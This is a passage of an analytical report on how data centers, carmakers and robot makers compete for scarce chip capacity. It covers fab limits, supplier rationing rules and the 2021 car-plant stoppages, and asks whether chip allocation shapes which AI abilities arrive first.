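# How data centers, cars and robots compete for chips, and whether it decides which AI abilities come first

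## The chips that data centers, cars and robots use

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. Data centers use chips to train and run AI models, cars use them for everything from braking to driver assistance, and robots use them to perceive their surroundings and move. Buyers in these markets depend on some of the same factories, which since 2025 have not made enough chips to fill every order. Suppliers' choices about which buyers to serve might determine whether software abilities or physical ones, such as driving and walking, come first. Whether they do depends partly on who makes the chips and which chips each machine needs.

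### From design to finished chip

Logic chips do a device's calculations, and memory chips hold its data. Oxman (2026) treated these as the two main types in testimony to the US House of Representatives. Cars and robots also contain many power chips, which switch and regulate electric current, and analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as the voltage from a sensor.

The OECD study *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Panama* divides chipmaking into three steps, which all of these chips go through: design, wafer fabrication, and assembly, testing and packaging. Designers decide what the chip must do, lay out its circuits with specialized software and check the layout before anyone makes it. Design needs little machinery but accounts for about half of the value the industry adds. Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, is "fabless", meaning that it relies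 on other companies' factories.

Chips are fabricated in a factory, or fab, where machines build up the circuits on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The machines deposit a layer of material, project a pattern onto it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and repeat the process for the next layer. Each finished wafer carries many copies of a chip. Nearly two thirds of the industry's capital spending goes into fabrication. Foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC, make chips under contract for designers without fabs. The three big memory makers (Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States) design and fabricate their own.

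A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, mounts them in protective cases with electrical contacts, and tests them. Foundries and memory makers do some of this themselves, and specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor do much of the rest.

The industry measures a fab's capacity as the maximum number of wafers it can process per month. The OECD's *The chip landscape* points out that this measure doesn't account for the type of chip, its size or the share that work. The same number of wafers can therefore yield very different numbers of chips. A 300 mm wafer has room for at most about 65 dies of 800 square millimeters, the size of the largest AI chips, but more than 6,000 dies of 10 square millimeters, a plausible size for a simple control chip.

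A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named by a length in nanometers (nm). A smaller number means more transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit, in the same area. Below about 16 nm, the numbers are more marketing labels than measurements. TSMC's 3-nanometer family is called N3. A mature node is an older process, roughly 28 nm and above. Mature nodes are still useful because they are cheap and well understood, and some chips, such as those that switch the current to a motor, gain little from smaller transistors.

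DRAM is the working memory in nearly all computers, and its makers produce several types of it on shared lines. LPDDR is a low-power type used in phones, cars, robots and some AI servers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies right beside an AI chip that supplies it with data much faster than separate memory chips could. Each gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Putting HBM that close to a logic chip requires advanced packaging, which joins several dies on one base with connections far finer than a circuit board allows. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS.

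### What is inside each machine

Accelerators do most of the computing in an AI data center. A current example, NVIDIA's Rubin, has two dies, each as large as a lithography machine can pattern in one exposure. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each die at around 800 square millimeters. Together the dies hold 336 billion transistors, and TSMC makes them on N3P, a variant of N3. Beside them sit up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM in production, in what SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counts as eight stacks. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), Rubin Ultra, the version due in 2027, will stay on N3P and on a type of CoWoS packaging.

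Data centers buy other chips besides accelerators. Wccftech describes Nvidia's module as two Rubin chips and one general-purpose processor, with both LPDDR5X and HBM4 memory. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) gives 1,536 gigabytes of memory for each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's newest racks. The racks also need power supplies, which contain many power chips. I-Connect007 reported that the US Semiconductor Industry Association and Deloitte found the full range of chip types in a server rack when they analyzed its parts on paper.

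A car is nearly the opposite, with a great many cheap chips and a handful of expensive ones. In *The next automotive semiconductor cycle*, an analysis for the market research firm Yole Group, Boulay estimates that a typical 2025 passenger car has roughly 900 semiconductor devices, 93% of them on older nodes. More than 700 are power and analog parts, typically made on processes between 350 and 40 nm. The rest include microcontrollers, which a modern car needs to run. Each is a complete small computer on one chip that controls a function such as the anti-lock brakes, an airbag or the windshield wipers. The trade fair embedded world (2026) gives 25 to 35 microcontrollers for a typical car and 60 to 70 for a luxury model, while Boulay gives more than 90, though the two may define the part or the car differently.

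The car's driving computer is the exception. Boulay reports that processors for driver assistance use nodes as advanced as 5 nm and can cost over $100 each. TSMC sells car-grade versions of its main processes for such chips. It describes the newest, N3A, as based on N3E, which is in the same family as the process used for Rubin. Driver-assistance and infotainment systems widely use older generations of DRAM, DDR4 and LPDDR4. S&P Global (2026) estimates that a small group including Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix controls roughly 90% of the car DRAM supply.

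Like a car, a humanoid robot has one powerful on-board computer and many simpler chips around it. The main computer is on board because balance and movement cannot wait for an answer from a distant data center. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) describes one such computer, a 130-watt module with 128 gigabytes of LPDDR5X memory. The general-purpose processor in Nvidia's data-center module has twelve times as much memory. Jetson Thor's graphics processor belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose data-center version uses a 4-nanometer process, so the robot chip very probably comes from an advanced node too. The robot's other electronics are motor drivers, which feed current to the joints, plus microcontrollers, cameras and motion sensors. The closest guide to how these are made is the general pattern in the OECD's *The chip landscape*,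 where microcontrollers are mostly made at 22 to 90 nm and power and analog chips mostly at 90 nm and above.

The table compares the chips in data centers, cars and robots. Rows that share a letter use the same kind of production line: A for advanced logic, D for DRAM, M for mature logic, and P for power and analog chips.

| Machine and part | Node | Memory | Packaging | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
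| Data center: accelerator (Rubin) and its host processor | 3 nm class | HBM4 and LPDDR5X | Advanced (CoWoS) for the accelerator | A, D |
| Data center: power supplies | Mostly 90 nm and above | None | Conventional | P |
| Car: driving computer | Down to 5 nm | LPDDR4, DDR4 | Conventional | A, D |
| Car: microcontrollers | Mostly 22–90 nm | Small amounts on the chip | Conventional | M |
| Car: power and analog chips | 40–350 nm | None | Conventional | P |
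| Robot: on-board computer (Jetson Thor) | Probably 4 nm class | LPDDR5X | Conventional | A, D |
| Robot: microcontrollers | Mostly 22–90 nm | Small amounts on the chip | Conventional | M |
| Robot: motor drivers, analog sensor chips | Mostly 90 nm and above | None | Conventional | P |

The grouping matters because fabs can rarely switch from one group of chips to another. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD's data that can make advanced logic, 96% make nothing else. Of the 79 that can make memory (DRAM or flash, which is used for storage), more than 88% make only memory. Older fabs are more flexible. Only about a quarter of those that make mature logic are limited to it, and about 40% can also make analog and power chips. But a fab built for power or analog chips cannot make logic or memory, and the OECD adds that even two processes at the same node are not interchangeable. The percentages are rough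 because they come from commercial databases that contain many estimates.

An accelerator order does not directly take wafers away from a car's airbag controller. Data centers can most directly limit the supply to cars and robots of DRAM and the advanced logic chips used in on-board computers. Power chips are also shared, though less obviously. Hrishikesh S, writing for S&P Global, notes that data-center power supplies and cars use power transistors from the same production lines and packaging plants, and that suppliers have been serving data centers first. Advanced packaging is hardly shared yet. Boulay does not expect carmakers to adopt processors made of several joined dies before about 2027 or 2028.

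Chips with the same letter can also be made on different processes. The makers of a car processor on a 5 nm line and an accelerator on a 3 nm line aren't competing for the same wafers this month, but they may well be competing for the same company's next fab.

### Why supply grows slowly

This sharing matters largely because manufacturers cannot add capacity whenever orders rise. The main obstacle is the building, since chipmaking tools can only be installed in a finished cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust in the air. Chiam and colleagues identify cleanroom space as the main constraint on both TSMC and the memory makers. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, or three to five years in total, in remarks quoted by SemiWiki.

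Recent projects support his point. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 for production in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) describes how the date was pushed back to 2028, then moved up to 2027 as AI demand grew. By October 2026 the target was the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's results call, and another N3 fab in Taiwan was due to reach volume production in the first half of 2028. In memory, Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in the second half of 2027, as Industrial Info Resources reported, and has moved the opening of its New York fab from 2028 to 2030.

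Physical limits don't account for all of the delay in building fabs. The Congressional Research Service lists late subsidies, a shortage of skilled workers and environmental reviews among the causes, and Intel postponed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing its own business needs and market demand. A manufacturer with eager customers can build faster than past construction times suggest, but only within limits.

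Chip supply is also limited by equipment. Processes at 5 nm and below need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. On its October 2026 call, TSMC described the supply of chipmaking equipment as still tight and forecast a tighter market for its chips in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC has historically expanded by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. Most of the new capacity will be at advanced nodes, which will do little for buyers of microcontrollers.

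Packaging capacity is quicker to expand than fab capacity. Packaging takes only 10 to 15% of the industry's capital spending, and Hrishikesh S estimates that bringing in a new packaging supplier takes upward of 25 weeks. That is slow for a carmaker with a stopped production line, but faster than building a fab.

Customers who cannot get wafers from one foundry also cannot quickly move their design to another, because engineers fit a chip's layout to one foundry's process. Wei estimated, according to Tom's Hardware, that customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip for a new process, and another one or two to qualify it and raise output. He was arguing that money alone will not make a rival foundry competitive, so he had reason to stress the difficulty. Still, his claim is consistent with the OECD's finding that processes at the same node are not interchangeable. Some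 customers arrange to use two foundries from the start, as Tesla has with Samsung and TSMC for its AI5 chip. For other customers, the choice of foundry is nearly fixed for the life of a product.

### The claim and its five premises

The claim is that how suppliers allocate scarce chip capacity decides whether software or physical AI abilities arrive first. It depends on all five premises below. If any of them fails, allocation may still raise costs or frustrate carmakers, but it does not decide the order. The section "What chip allocation does to the order in which AI abilities arrive" combines the premises after the report tests each one.

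1. Data centers, cars and robots depend on the same scarce inputs. The table gives a first answer, and the sections "Advanced wafers and packaging" and "High-bandwidth memory and the shortage of ordinary memory" test it in detail.
2. Supply cannot grow fast enough to serve everyone. The reasons above make this likely for the next two years or so; "Ways out of the shortage" looks for exceptions.
3. When there is not enough, suppliers favor data centers. This is the subject of "How scarce capacity is shared out among customers".
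4. The buyers who lose out end up with later products, and not just with higher bills. The best evidence is the car industry's experience, in "Older chips and the car-plant stoppages of 2021".
5. Chips are what limits robots, more than motors, training data or software do. "How much chip supply robots need" estimates the quantities, and "Whether chips are what holds robots back" weighs them against the other obstacles.

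## How scarce capacity is shared out among customers

Chip supply can decide which AI abilities come first only if suppliers favor data centers when they cannot fill every order. In many markets, a seller can raise its price until enough buyers drop out, so it does not need to favor anyone. Memory makers did roughly this in 2026. TSMC's chief executive promised not to, so the company must decide who gets its wafers.

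### Why TSMC does not simply raise prices

In June 2026, C.C. Wei told TSMC's shareholders that he would keep prices stable, even though it would be "a long time" before the company could meet demand (Morales, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*, 2026). *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes him calling the year's growth "insane". He expected supply and demand to balance eventually, partly because buyers would adapt. PC makers, for example, might put less memory in each machine.

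TSMC could probably charge more, since its customers need years to move a design to another foundry and few could leave at once. But the shortage already gives Intel and Samsung a chance to win back business, as van Gerven argues in *TSMC’s capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung* (2026), and a steep price rise would give customers another reason to pay for a second design for a rival foundry. Once the shortage ends, TSMC will also need customers to fill the fabs it is now building. Keeping those customers is a plausible motive for holding prices down, though this is an inference from TSMC's position.

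Memory prices have behaved very differently. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), finance chief Colette Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected prices to rise further the following year. She forecast that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of the fiscal year. One likely reason for the difference is that standard memory chips from the three big makers are close substitutes, so a maker that holds its price down gains little customer loyalty.

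When suppliers ration by price, a small buyer such as a robot maker may still get its memory by paying more, which makes its robots more expensive. When a foundry holds its prices and limits how many wafers each customer gets, the robot maker may be unable to buy them even if it is willing to pay more, and its robots may arrive late.

### Sharing in proportion to orders

The simplest way to ration is to give every customer the same fraction of its order. In August 2026, Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's growth doubling in the next fiscal year, but that the company expected to grow only about 70% because of limited supply. If the forecasts meant that sales would double, and Nvidia cut every order by the same proportion, each customer would get about 85% of what it had asked for.

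When a supplier shares out scarce capacity in proportion to orders, customers can get more by ordering more than they need. Suppose a supplier can make 100 units and two buyers each need 80. If both order 80, each gets 50. If one orders 160 instead, that buyer gets two thirds of the supply, or about 67 units, and the honest buyer gets 33. The honest buyer will presumably order 160 next time. Then each gets 50 again, but total orders have risen from 160 to 320.

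Suppose a supplier shares 100 units in proportion to orders, and two buyers each need 80. If one orders 80, the other can get everything it needs by ordering 320, which is four fifths of the 400 ordered in total. The first buyer is left with 20 units and would have to order 1,280 to get its own 80. They cannot both have 80 out of 100, so at least one of them always has a reason to raise its order. A Nash equilibrium is a set of orders that no buyer would gain by changing on its own, and here there is none. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that this can happen under proportional sharing. When it does, a buyer can justify any order above its real need.

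Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, called this behavior the rationing game and studied a version in which padding does have a limit. Several identical retailers place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If output falls short, each gets a share in proportion to its order. If output is sufficient, each receives its whole order, padding included. Each unit of unmet demand costs a retailer *p*, and each unsold unit costs it *h*.

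With unlimited supply, a retailer would order enough to cover its demand with probability *p*/(*p* + *h*). If a missed sale (*p*) costs nine times as much as a leftover unit (*h*), it would order enough to meet demand 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues proved that retailers who expect possible rationing order at least this much, and under mild conditions strictly more. Every retailer in the model is rational, so padding orders doesn't depend on panic or poor forecasting. Retailers are restrained by the chance that output turns out to be sufficient, because they would then have to pay for units they cannot sell. In the two-buyer example, everyone knows there are only 100 units, so nothing restrains the buyers.

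Padded orders also mislead the supplier. In the example, customers need 160 units and the supplier is 60 short, but once both buyers order 160, it appears to be 220 short. A supplier that expanded to meet those orders would have twice the capacity its customers need. This mistake is especially costly for chipmakers, because a fab takes years to build and the padding may have disappeared by the time it opens. Lee and colleagues add that buyers play the rationing game only when demand is rising, which is when suppliers are deciding how much to expand. The padding can also build up along a supply chain, as retailers inflate their orders to wholesalers and wholesalers inflate theirs to the manufacturer.

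Nvidia's customers have the same incentive. They know Nvidia is short of supply, so their forecasts may overstate demand. Nobody outside these companies can easily tell by how much.

Other rules remove the incentive to pad orders. Under uniform sharing, each buyer is entitled to an equal part of the supply. Buyers who want less than that get their whole order, and the rest divide what remains. A buyer in the example would get 50 whether it ordered 80 or 160, so it might as well order what it needs. But Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, showed that no rule that leads buyers to order honestly can also maximize their total profit. They also found that a rule that buyers can exploit by padding may lead the supplier to build more capacity than one that keeps orders honest, which could leave buyers better supplied.

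### Sharing by past purchases

A supplier can also divide scarce products according to each customer's past purchases rather than its current orders, so that customers gain nothing by ordering more than they need. Lee and colleagues report that General Motors divided scarce cars among its dealers by their sales records, and that Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard used the same method for fast-selling products.

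Allocating capacity by past sales creates a different incentive, however. In *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, Cachon and Lariviere analyze the car industry's version, "turn-and-earn", and show that buyers can influence their future allocations through what they sell now. A customer therefore has a reason to keep buying during a slump to protect its place in the next shortage. One that cuts its purchases may lose its share to others, which is one possible explanation for what happened to carmakers after they canceled chip orders in 2020 (see "Older chips and the car-plant stoppages of 2021").

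Because a new company has no record, it gets nothing if the rule is applied strictly, even if its product is better or its need more urgent than those of existing customers.

### Reserved capacity and prepayment

Suppliers can discourage padded orders most directly by making customers pay for what they order. Lee and colleagues describe a typical contract from the 1990s. A buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it can change the forecast by up to 30%, and four weeks after that by up to another 15%. It must then take what it ordered, which can be at most about 150 units if it first forecast 100.

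Long-term agreements extend this idea to several years. The customer reserves capacity and often pays part of the price in advance or agrees to pay for supply it doesn't use. This restores the restraint in Lee and colleagues' model, since a customer that pads its order must pay for the excess. Advance payment also helps the supplier finance new capacity and is better evidence of real demand than a forecast the customer can withdraw for free.

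Nvidia's supply commitments grew nearly eightfold in about a year, if the three reported figures use the same definition. Its commitments for production, supply and capacity were $50.3 billion in its quarterly filing for October 2025, quoted in *Primary documents*. By August 2026 they had reached $279 billion, mainly because of long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to the Korean report *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026). Three months later they were $390 billion, or $540 billion including commitments to customers, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

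Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026), so what it sold cost about $29 billion to produce. At that rate, $390 billion of supply would pay for more than three years of production. The contracts probably cover a shorter time, since Nvidia expects both its sales and its memory costs to rise.

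Some of these commitments create capacity that would not otherwise exist. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small circuit boards on which finished chips sit. Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level by the third quarter of 2028. Robot makers lose little if Nvidia pays for factories that nobody else would have built. But until memory makers can open enough new fabs, each memory wafer reserved for Nvidia is one that other customers cannot have.

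Binding commitments can be expensive for the customer too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 for excess stock and purchase obligations after the US government began to require export licenses for the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. Nvidia could easily absorb the loss, but a $4.5 million charge could ruin a small robot maker. Binding contracts make it costly for customers to exaggerate their demand, but they also favor companies that can absorb the loss if they order too much.

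In August 2026, SiliconANGLE advised corporate buyers to seek multiyear commitments for specified quantities, judging that certainty of supply was worth far more than a small discount.

### Serving the most valuable and most credible customers

Suppliers also consider which customers will earn them the most. Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC as a "kingmaker" on its N3 lines and say that AI customers had clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. Their reasons are that AI chips sell for more, that AI has driven most of TSMC's growth while the phone and PC markets have stopped growing, and that AI customers can forecast their needs several years ahead.

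The price of the chip is the weakest of these reasons. An accelerator costs much more than a phone processor, but it also takes up much more of a wafer, and TSMC is short of wafers. The relevant measure is therefore profit per wafer. Accelerators may still do well by that measure, because TSMC can sell advanced packaging along with the wafer.

Memory for AI accelerators is not always more profitable to make, either. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that margins on ordinary DRAM had nearly matched or even exceeded those on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind accelerators use. They concluded that customers would have to pay more to get memory makers to move more wafers to HBM. Data centers still benefit when wafers stay with ordinary DRAM, because servers use a lot of it too.

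Growth and reliable forecasts better explain TSMC's priorities. Before a foundry builds a fab, it needs to believe that its customers, and their customers, will still want the chips in several years. Large cloud companies can persuade it with their spending plans. Kress expected the five largest to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, and Amazon's cloud business was due to install two million more Nvidia chips by mid-2028.

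The AI labs were less convincing on their own because, Kress said, they were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. Nvidia therefore invested nearly $50 billion in them and agreed to provide credit support for almost two gigawatts of computing for one lab. It expected the labs it supports to bring in about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. This support makes the forecasts weaker evidence of independent demand, and Kress acknowledged that some people would call the arrangement circular. It also shows that a young company with a poor credit record can get a place in the queue for chips if a rich company backs it.

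Favored customers have received a larger share of the scarce supply, but still less than they want. Van Gerven cites a report by The Information that TSMC told Nvidia and Broadcom, another designer of AI chips, that it could not give them all the capacity they had asked for.

The evidence that TSMC favors data centers over phones and PCs is fairly good, although it comes mostly from analysts' estimates rather than TSMC's own accounts. There is less evidence about cars and robots, because Chiam and colleagues compare AI with consumer electronics. Phone makers buy advanced wafers in far larger numbers than robot makers do, so TSMC gains much more by cutting supply to phone makers.

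### What the rules would do to a small robot maker

Suppose again that capacity is 100 and two data-center buyers need 80 each, and that a small robot maker with no purchase history also needs 2.

| How the supplier shares out 100 units | Each data-center buyer gets | The robot maker gets |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to orders, and everyone orders what they need | 49.4 | 1.2 |
| In proportion to orders, and the data-center buyers order 160 each | 49.7 | 0.6 |
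| By past purchases | 50 | 0 |
| By long-term agreement, and the data-center buyers reserve everything | 50 | 0 |
| By price, and the robot maker outbids the others | 49 | 2 |
| Uniform sharing | 49 | 2 |

Depending on the supplier's rule for sharing out capacity, the robot maker could get anything from none to all of what it needs, while the data-center buyers' share hardly changes. The supplier could serve the robot maker in full with almost no effect on its large customers. The risk for a small buyer is that the supplier uses a rule that leaves it out.

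Padding its order is also riskier for the robot maker. If the others order 160 units each, it would need to order about 6.5 to receive 2. If more supply then appeared, it might have to pay for more than three times what it can use. Offering a higher price could be better, since it needs so few chips, but only if the supplier is willing to sell to the highest bidder.

A small robot maker is unlikely to order wafers from TSMC. It is more likely to buy a finished module, such as Nvidia's Jetson Thor, and rely on Nvidia's purchase history and contracts, which are among the best in the industry. But it also depends on how Nvidia divides its own supply. Blackwood calculates that data centers brought in about 93% of the company's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. All of Nvidia's other businesses together brought in about $8.2 billion.

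Nvidia therefore has little immediate reason to put robot makers first, but it has reasons to keep them supplied. The modules need few wafers, and Nvidia presents robots as a future market. Some robot customers are also large data-center customers. Kress announced, alongside the order for two million chips, that Amazon would use Jetson and Nvidia's robotics software in its warehouse robots. Nvidia would be unwise to keep Amazon waiting for modules, but a startup that buys a few hundred of them has no such leverage.

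### Why suppliers keep their other customers

A supplier that served only its most profitable customers would depend on them completely, so selling to carmakers as well reduces its risk. Blackwood describes AI infrastructure demand as the main determinant of Nvidia's financial performance, and Nvidia's suppliers face the same risk. If data-center spending fell, a foundry or memory maker that had turned everyone else away would have idle production lines and few customers willing to return.

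Carmakers also offer chipmakers longer-lasting and more predictable demand than AI companies do. Car chips have to pass long safety and reliability tests, so carmakers tend to keep the same part for years, whereas Nvidia moved its main accelerator from a 4-nanometer process to N3 between two generations. Car chips can therefore help keep an older line busy after accelerators have left it. TSMC's car-grade version of N3 suggests that the company wants this business at advanced nodes too. Memory makers have similar reasons to supply carmakers, and "Ways out of the shortage" covers Micron's supply to Tesla as an example.

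These considerations protect existing customers better than new ones. A carmaker with a steady purchase history can reasonably expect to keep some of its supply, even if most new capacity goes to data centers. An independent robot startup has no purchase history or large orders. Tesla is in a stronger position to buy chips for the humanoid robot it is developing, because it has the purchase history and budget of a car company.

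## Older chips and the car-plant stoppages of 2021

In 2021 carmakers in North America, Europe and Asia halted assembly lines because they could not get chips, many of which cost a few dollars or less. The stoppages are the best test of the premise that buyers who lose their place with chip suppliers face product delays as well as higher prices. Most of the missing chips came from mature nodes, where supply has tightened again since 2025 for a different reason.

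### How carmakers ran out of chips

When the pandemic closed car plants and showrooms in spring 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and canceled chip orders. The shutdowns freed capacity at the foundries, according to TPCA Show's *TSMC fully supports automotive chips* (2021), a market note from a Taiwanese trade fair. Makers of phones, PCs and network equipment soon took that capacity, because people working and studying at home were buying more of their products. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that chip factories ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021.

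TSMC's figures give an idea of how far car-chip production fell. In May 2021 the company said that its output of microcontrollers that year would be 60% higher than in 2020 and 30% higher than in 2019 (Taipei Times, 2021). If output in 2019 was 100, it would be 130 in 2021, so it must have been about 81 in 2020, a cut of almost a fifth.

Car sales recovered in the second half of 2020, much sooner than carmakers had planned. Carmakers ordered chips again, but other customers now had the production capacity. TSMC's C.C. Wei, quoted by Supply Chain Dive, said it takes six months or more to get from chip production to car production. A foundry makes wafers for a chip company such as NXP, which sells the finished chips to a parts maker such as Bosch, which builds them into control units for the carmaker. The US Department of Commerce found that buyers often did not know where their chips came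 from and that producers often had no clear view of demand.

Carmakers had little stock to cover the wait. The median stock of the chips that buyers found hardest to get fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021, according to a Commerce Department survey of more than 150 companies. The department pointed out that a factory with three to five days of stock may have to close if a chip plant overseas stops for two or three weeks. The survey was voluntary and asked about the scarcest products, so it makes chip stocks in general look lower than they were. But the scarcest chips are the ones that stop an assembly line, because a carmaker cannot sell a car that lacks an essential part such as its airbag controller.

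The chips in shortest supply were older types. The department listed microcontrollers at nodes from 40 to 250 nm, analog chips at 40 to 800 nm, and optical chips for sensors and switches at 65 to 180 nm.

The consulting firm AlixPartners (2021) forecast in September that the shortage would reduce that year's production by 7.7 million vehicles and carmakers' revenue by $210 billion. The Commerce Department said in January 2022 that carmakers had built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected. Carmakers worldwide built about 80 million vehicles in 2021, so the loss was almost 9% of what they would otherwise have made. Both figures measure the loss against planned production, which may have been too optimistic.

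Some carmakers kept lines running by leaving out features. General Motors dropped wireless charging, HD radio and the system that switches the engine off at red lights from some of its cars, according to Supply Chain Dive. Others used chips they had stored. By September these stockpiles were gone and other industries had no chips to spare, The Japan Times (2021) reported.

Carmakers would surely have paid far more for the missing chips if money could have produced them in time. TSMC reported that the car industry brought in only about 3% of its revenue in 2020 and 4%, or a little over $2 billion, in 2021. That $2 billion is about a hundredth of the revenue AlixPartners expected carmakers to lose. TSMC is only one of their suppliers, but the gap is large enough to show that the chips were worth much more to carmakers than they cost. Because production lines were full and the wait was at least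 six months, a higher bid could not restart a plant that had already run out.

### How much of the loss was due to allocation

In late January 2021, AlixPartners expected the car industry to lose $61 billion in revenue to the chip shortage. In February a winter storm in Texas cut the power to several chip factories, and in March a fire damaged a plant in Japan belonging to Renesas, one of the largest makers of car microcontrollers. AlixPartners raised its forecast to $110 billion in May. Over the summer, Covid lockdowns closed plants in Malaysia, where many chipmakers package their products, and in September AlixPartners raised its forecast again, to $210 billion.

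The January forecast came before these three events, so it roughly measures the harm from the canceled orders and the slow return to the queue. At $61 billion, it is 29% of the final figure. That estimate could be too low, because forecasters may have underestimated this harm at first and corrected themselves later. Carmakers with a few weeks of stock and a firm claim on capacity would also have coped better with a storm or a fire. But suppliers' choices did not cause all of the $61 billion, since the carmakers gave up their own places in the queue.

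Low investment in older types of chip made the shortage worse. The Commerce Department reported that chipmakers had trouble buying equipment to make these chips even before 2020, while demand from electric cars and 5G phones was growing. Median demand for the chips in its survey was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Few companies had wanted to build more factories, because older chips sell for little and a new factory has to compete with old ones whose machines were paid off years ago. Even if no carmaker had canceled an order, factories already running at over 90% of capacity could hardly have served everyone, and the shortage would have been spread over more industries.

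Hoarding is harder to measure. TSMC planned to make 30% more car microcontrollers than in 2019, but the world built about 13% fewer vehicles. Some of the extra chips went into cars with more electronics, and some replaced chips that Renesas could not make. Parts makers and distributors may have stored others, which the padded orders described in the previous section would have encouraged. The final buyers probably did not hold large stocks of the scarcest chips, given the survey's figure of less than five days of inventory. Many cars were probably waiting for some other part, since one missing chip is enough to stop production.

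The best evidence on how chips were allocated is what TSMC did when governments pressed it to help. In May 2021, just after the US Department of Commerce had held a second round of meetings with chipmakers and buyers, TSMC said it had taken "unprecedented actions", including moving capacity from customers in other industries to carmakers. Euronews (2021) quoted it as saying that it had done so with "a fixed short-term capacity", which means it made more car chips largely by giving other customers less. Its microcontroller output was up 30% in the first half of the year, according to TPCA Show.

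The effort was small for TSMC. Even if every car chip it made in 2020 had been a microcontroller, a 60% increase would have been worth less than 2% of its revenue that year. The share of wafers would be somewhat higher, because older wafers are cheaper. The small robot maker in the previous section's example is in the same position as the carmakers. TSMC could have protected carmakers earlier with a similarly small effort if it had known how soon they would start ordering again.

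But the stoppages continued, and AlixPartners nearly doubled its estimate of the damage in the four months after TSMC's announcement. One reason was the delay between making a chip and building a car. The research firm IHS Markit, cited by Supply Chain Dive, expected microcontroller makers to catch up with current demand by the end of 2021 but to have no spare capacity to make up for the cars lost earlier. Another reason was that the closures in Malaysia held up chips after they had left the foundry.

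Allocation therefore explains why the car industry in particular ran short in the winter of 2020–21, and why it took so long to recover its place in the queue. It probably explains a minority of the year's total loss, because capacity was too low to supply every buyer and accidents caused much of the growth in losses after January.

### What carries over to AI

In 2021 carmakers lost chip capacity to makers of phones, PCs and network equipment, which use many of the same older chips, rather than to makers of AI accelerators. Nvidia's A100, the leading accelerator at the time, was made on a 7 nm process, which could not have produced a microcontroller designed for 90 nm. The stoppages are therefore not a precedent for data centers pushing cars aside, though they are sometimes mentioned as one.

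The 2021 shortage shows that a lack of cheap chips can stop production of an expensive product for months. A robot maker faces the same risk as a carmaker because it also needs many different chips from several suppliers. A humanoid robot missing only the motor drivers for one leg is no more use than a car missing its airbag controller. The shortage also suggests that governments can help an industry they care about, at least when it needs little chip-making capacity. Carmakers employ millions of people and had ministers arguing for them, and a robot startup would probably get less attention.

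The way carmakers lost their place in line for chips is less relevant. They canceled orders during a slump in 2020, a mistake they could avoid repeating, and most have learned to be more careful. TSMC now favors AI customers because it expects them to grow, and a robot maker can do nothing to match a cloud company's purchasing record.

The 2021 shortage reduced the number of cars built, but carmakers still knew how to make them. Engineers could also keep developing the next model, because that takes hundreds of parts rather than millions. If robots follow the same pattern, a shortage of older chips would delay mass production much more than it would delay the first robot able to do a task. The 2021 shortage is therefore good evidence for the premise if "later products" means products in large numbers, but weak evidence if it means new abilities.

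### From shortage to glut, and the Nexperia dispute

The shortage turned into a surplus after 2022. Sales of phones and PCs fell, customers used up the chips they had stored, and factories that companies had ordered during the shortage began to open. According to the US Department of Commerce, the chip industry was on course to spend almost $150 billion on new capacity in 2021, after never spending more than $115 billion in a year. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, describes the years that followed as a "race to the bottom" in wafer prices. Li (2026) reports in *China power chip makers raise prices* that Chinese makers of power chips fought price wars at the cheap end of the market.

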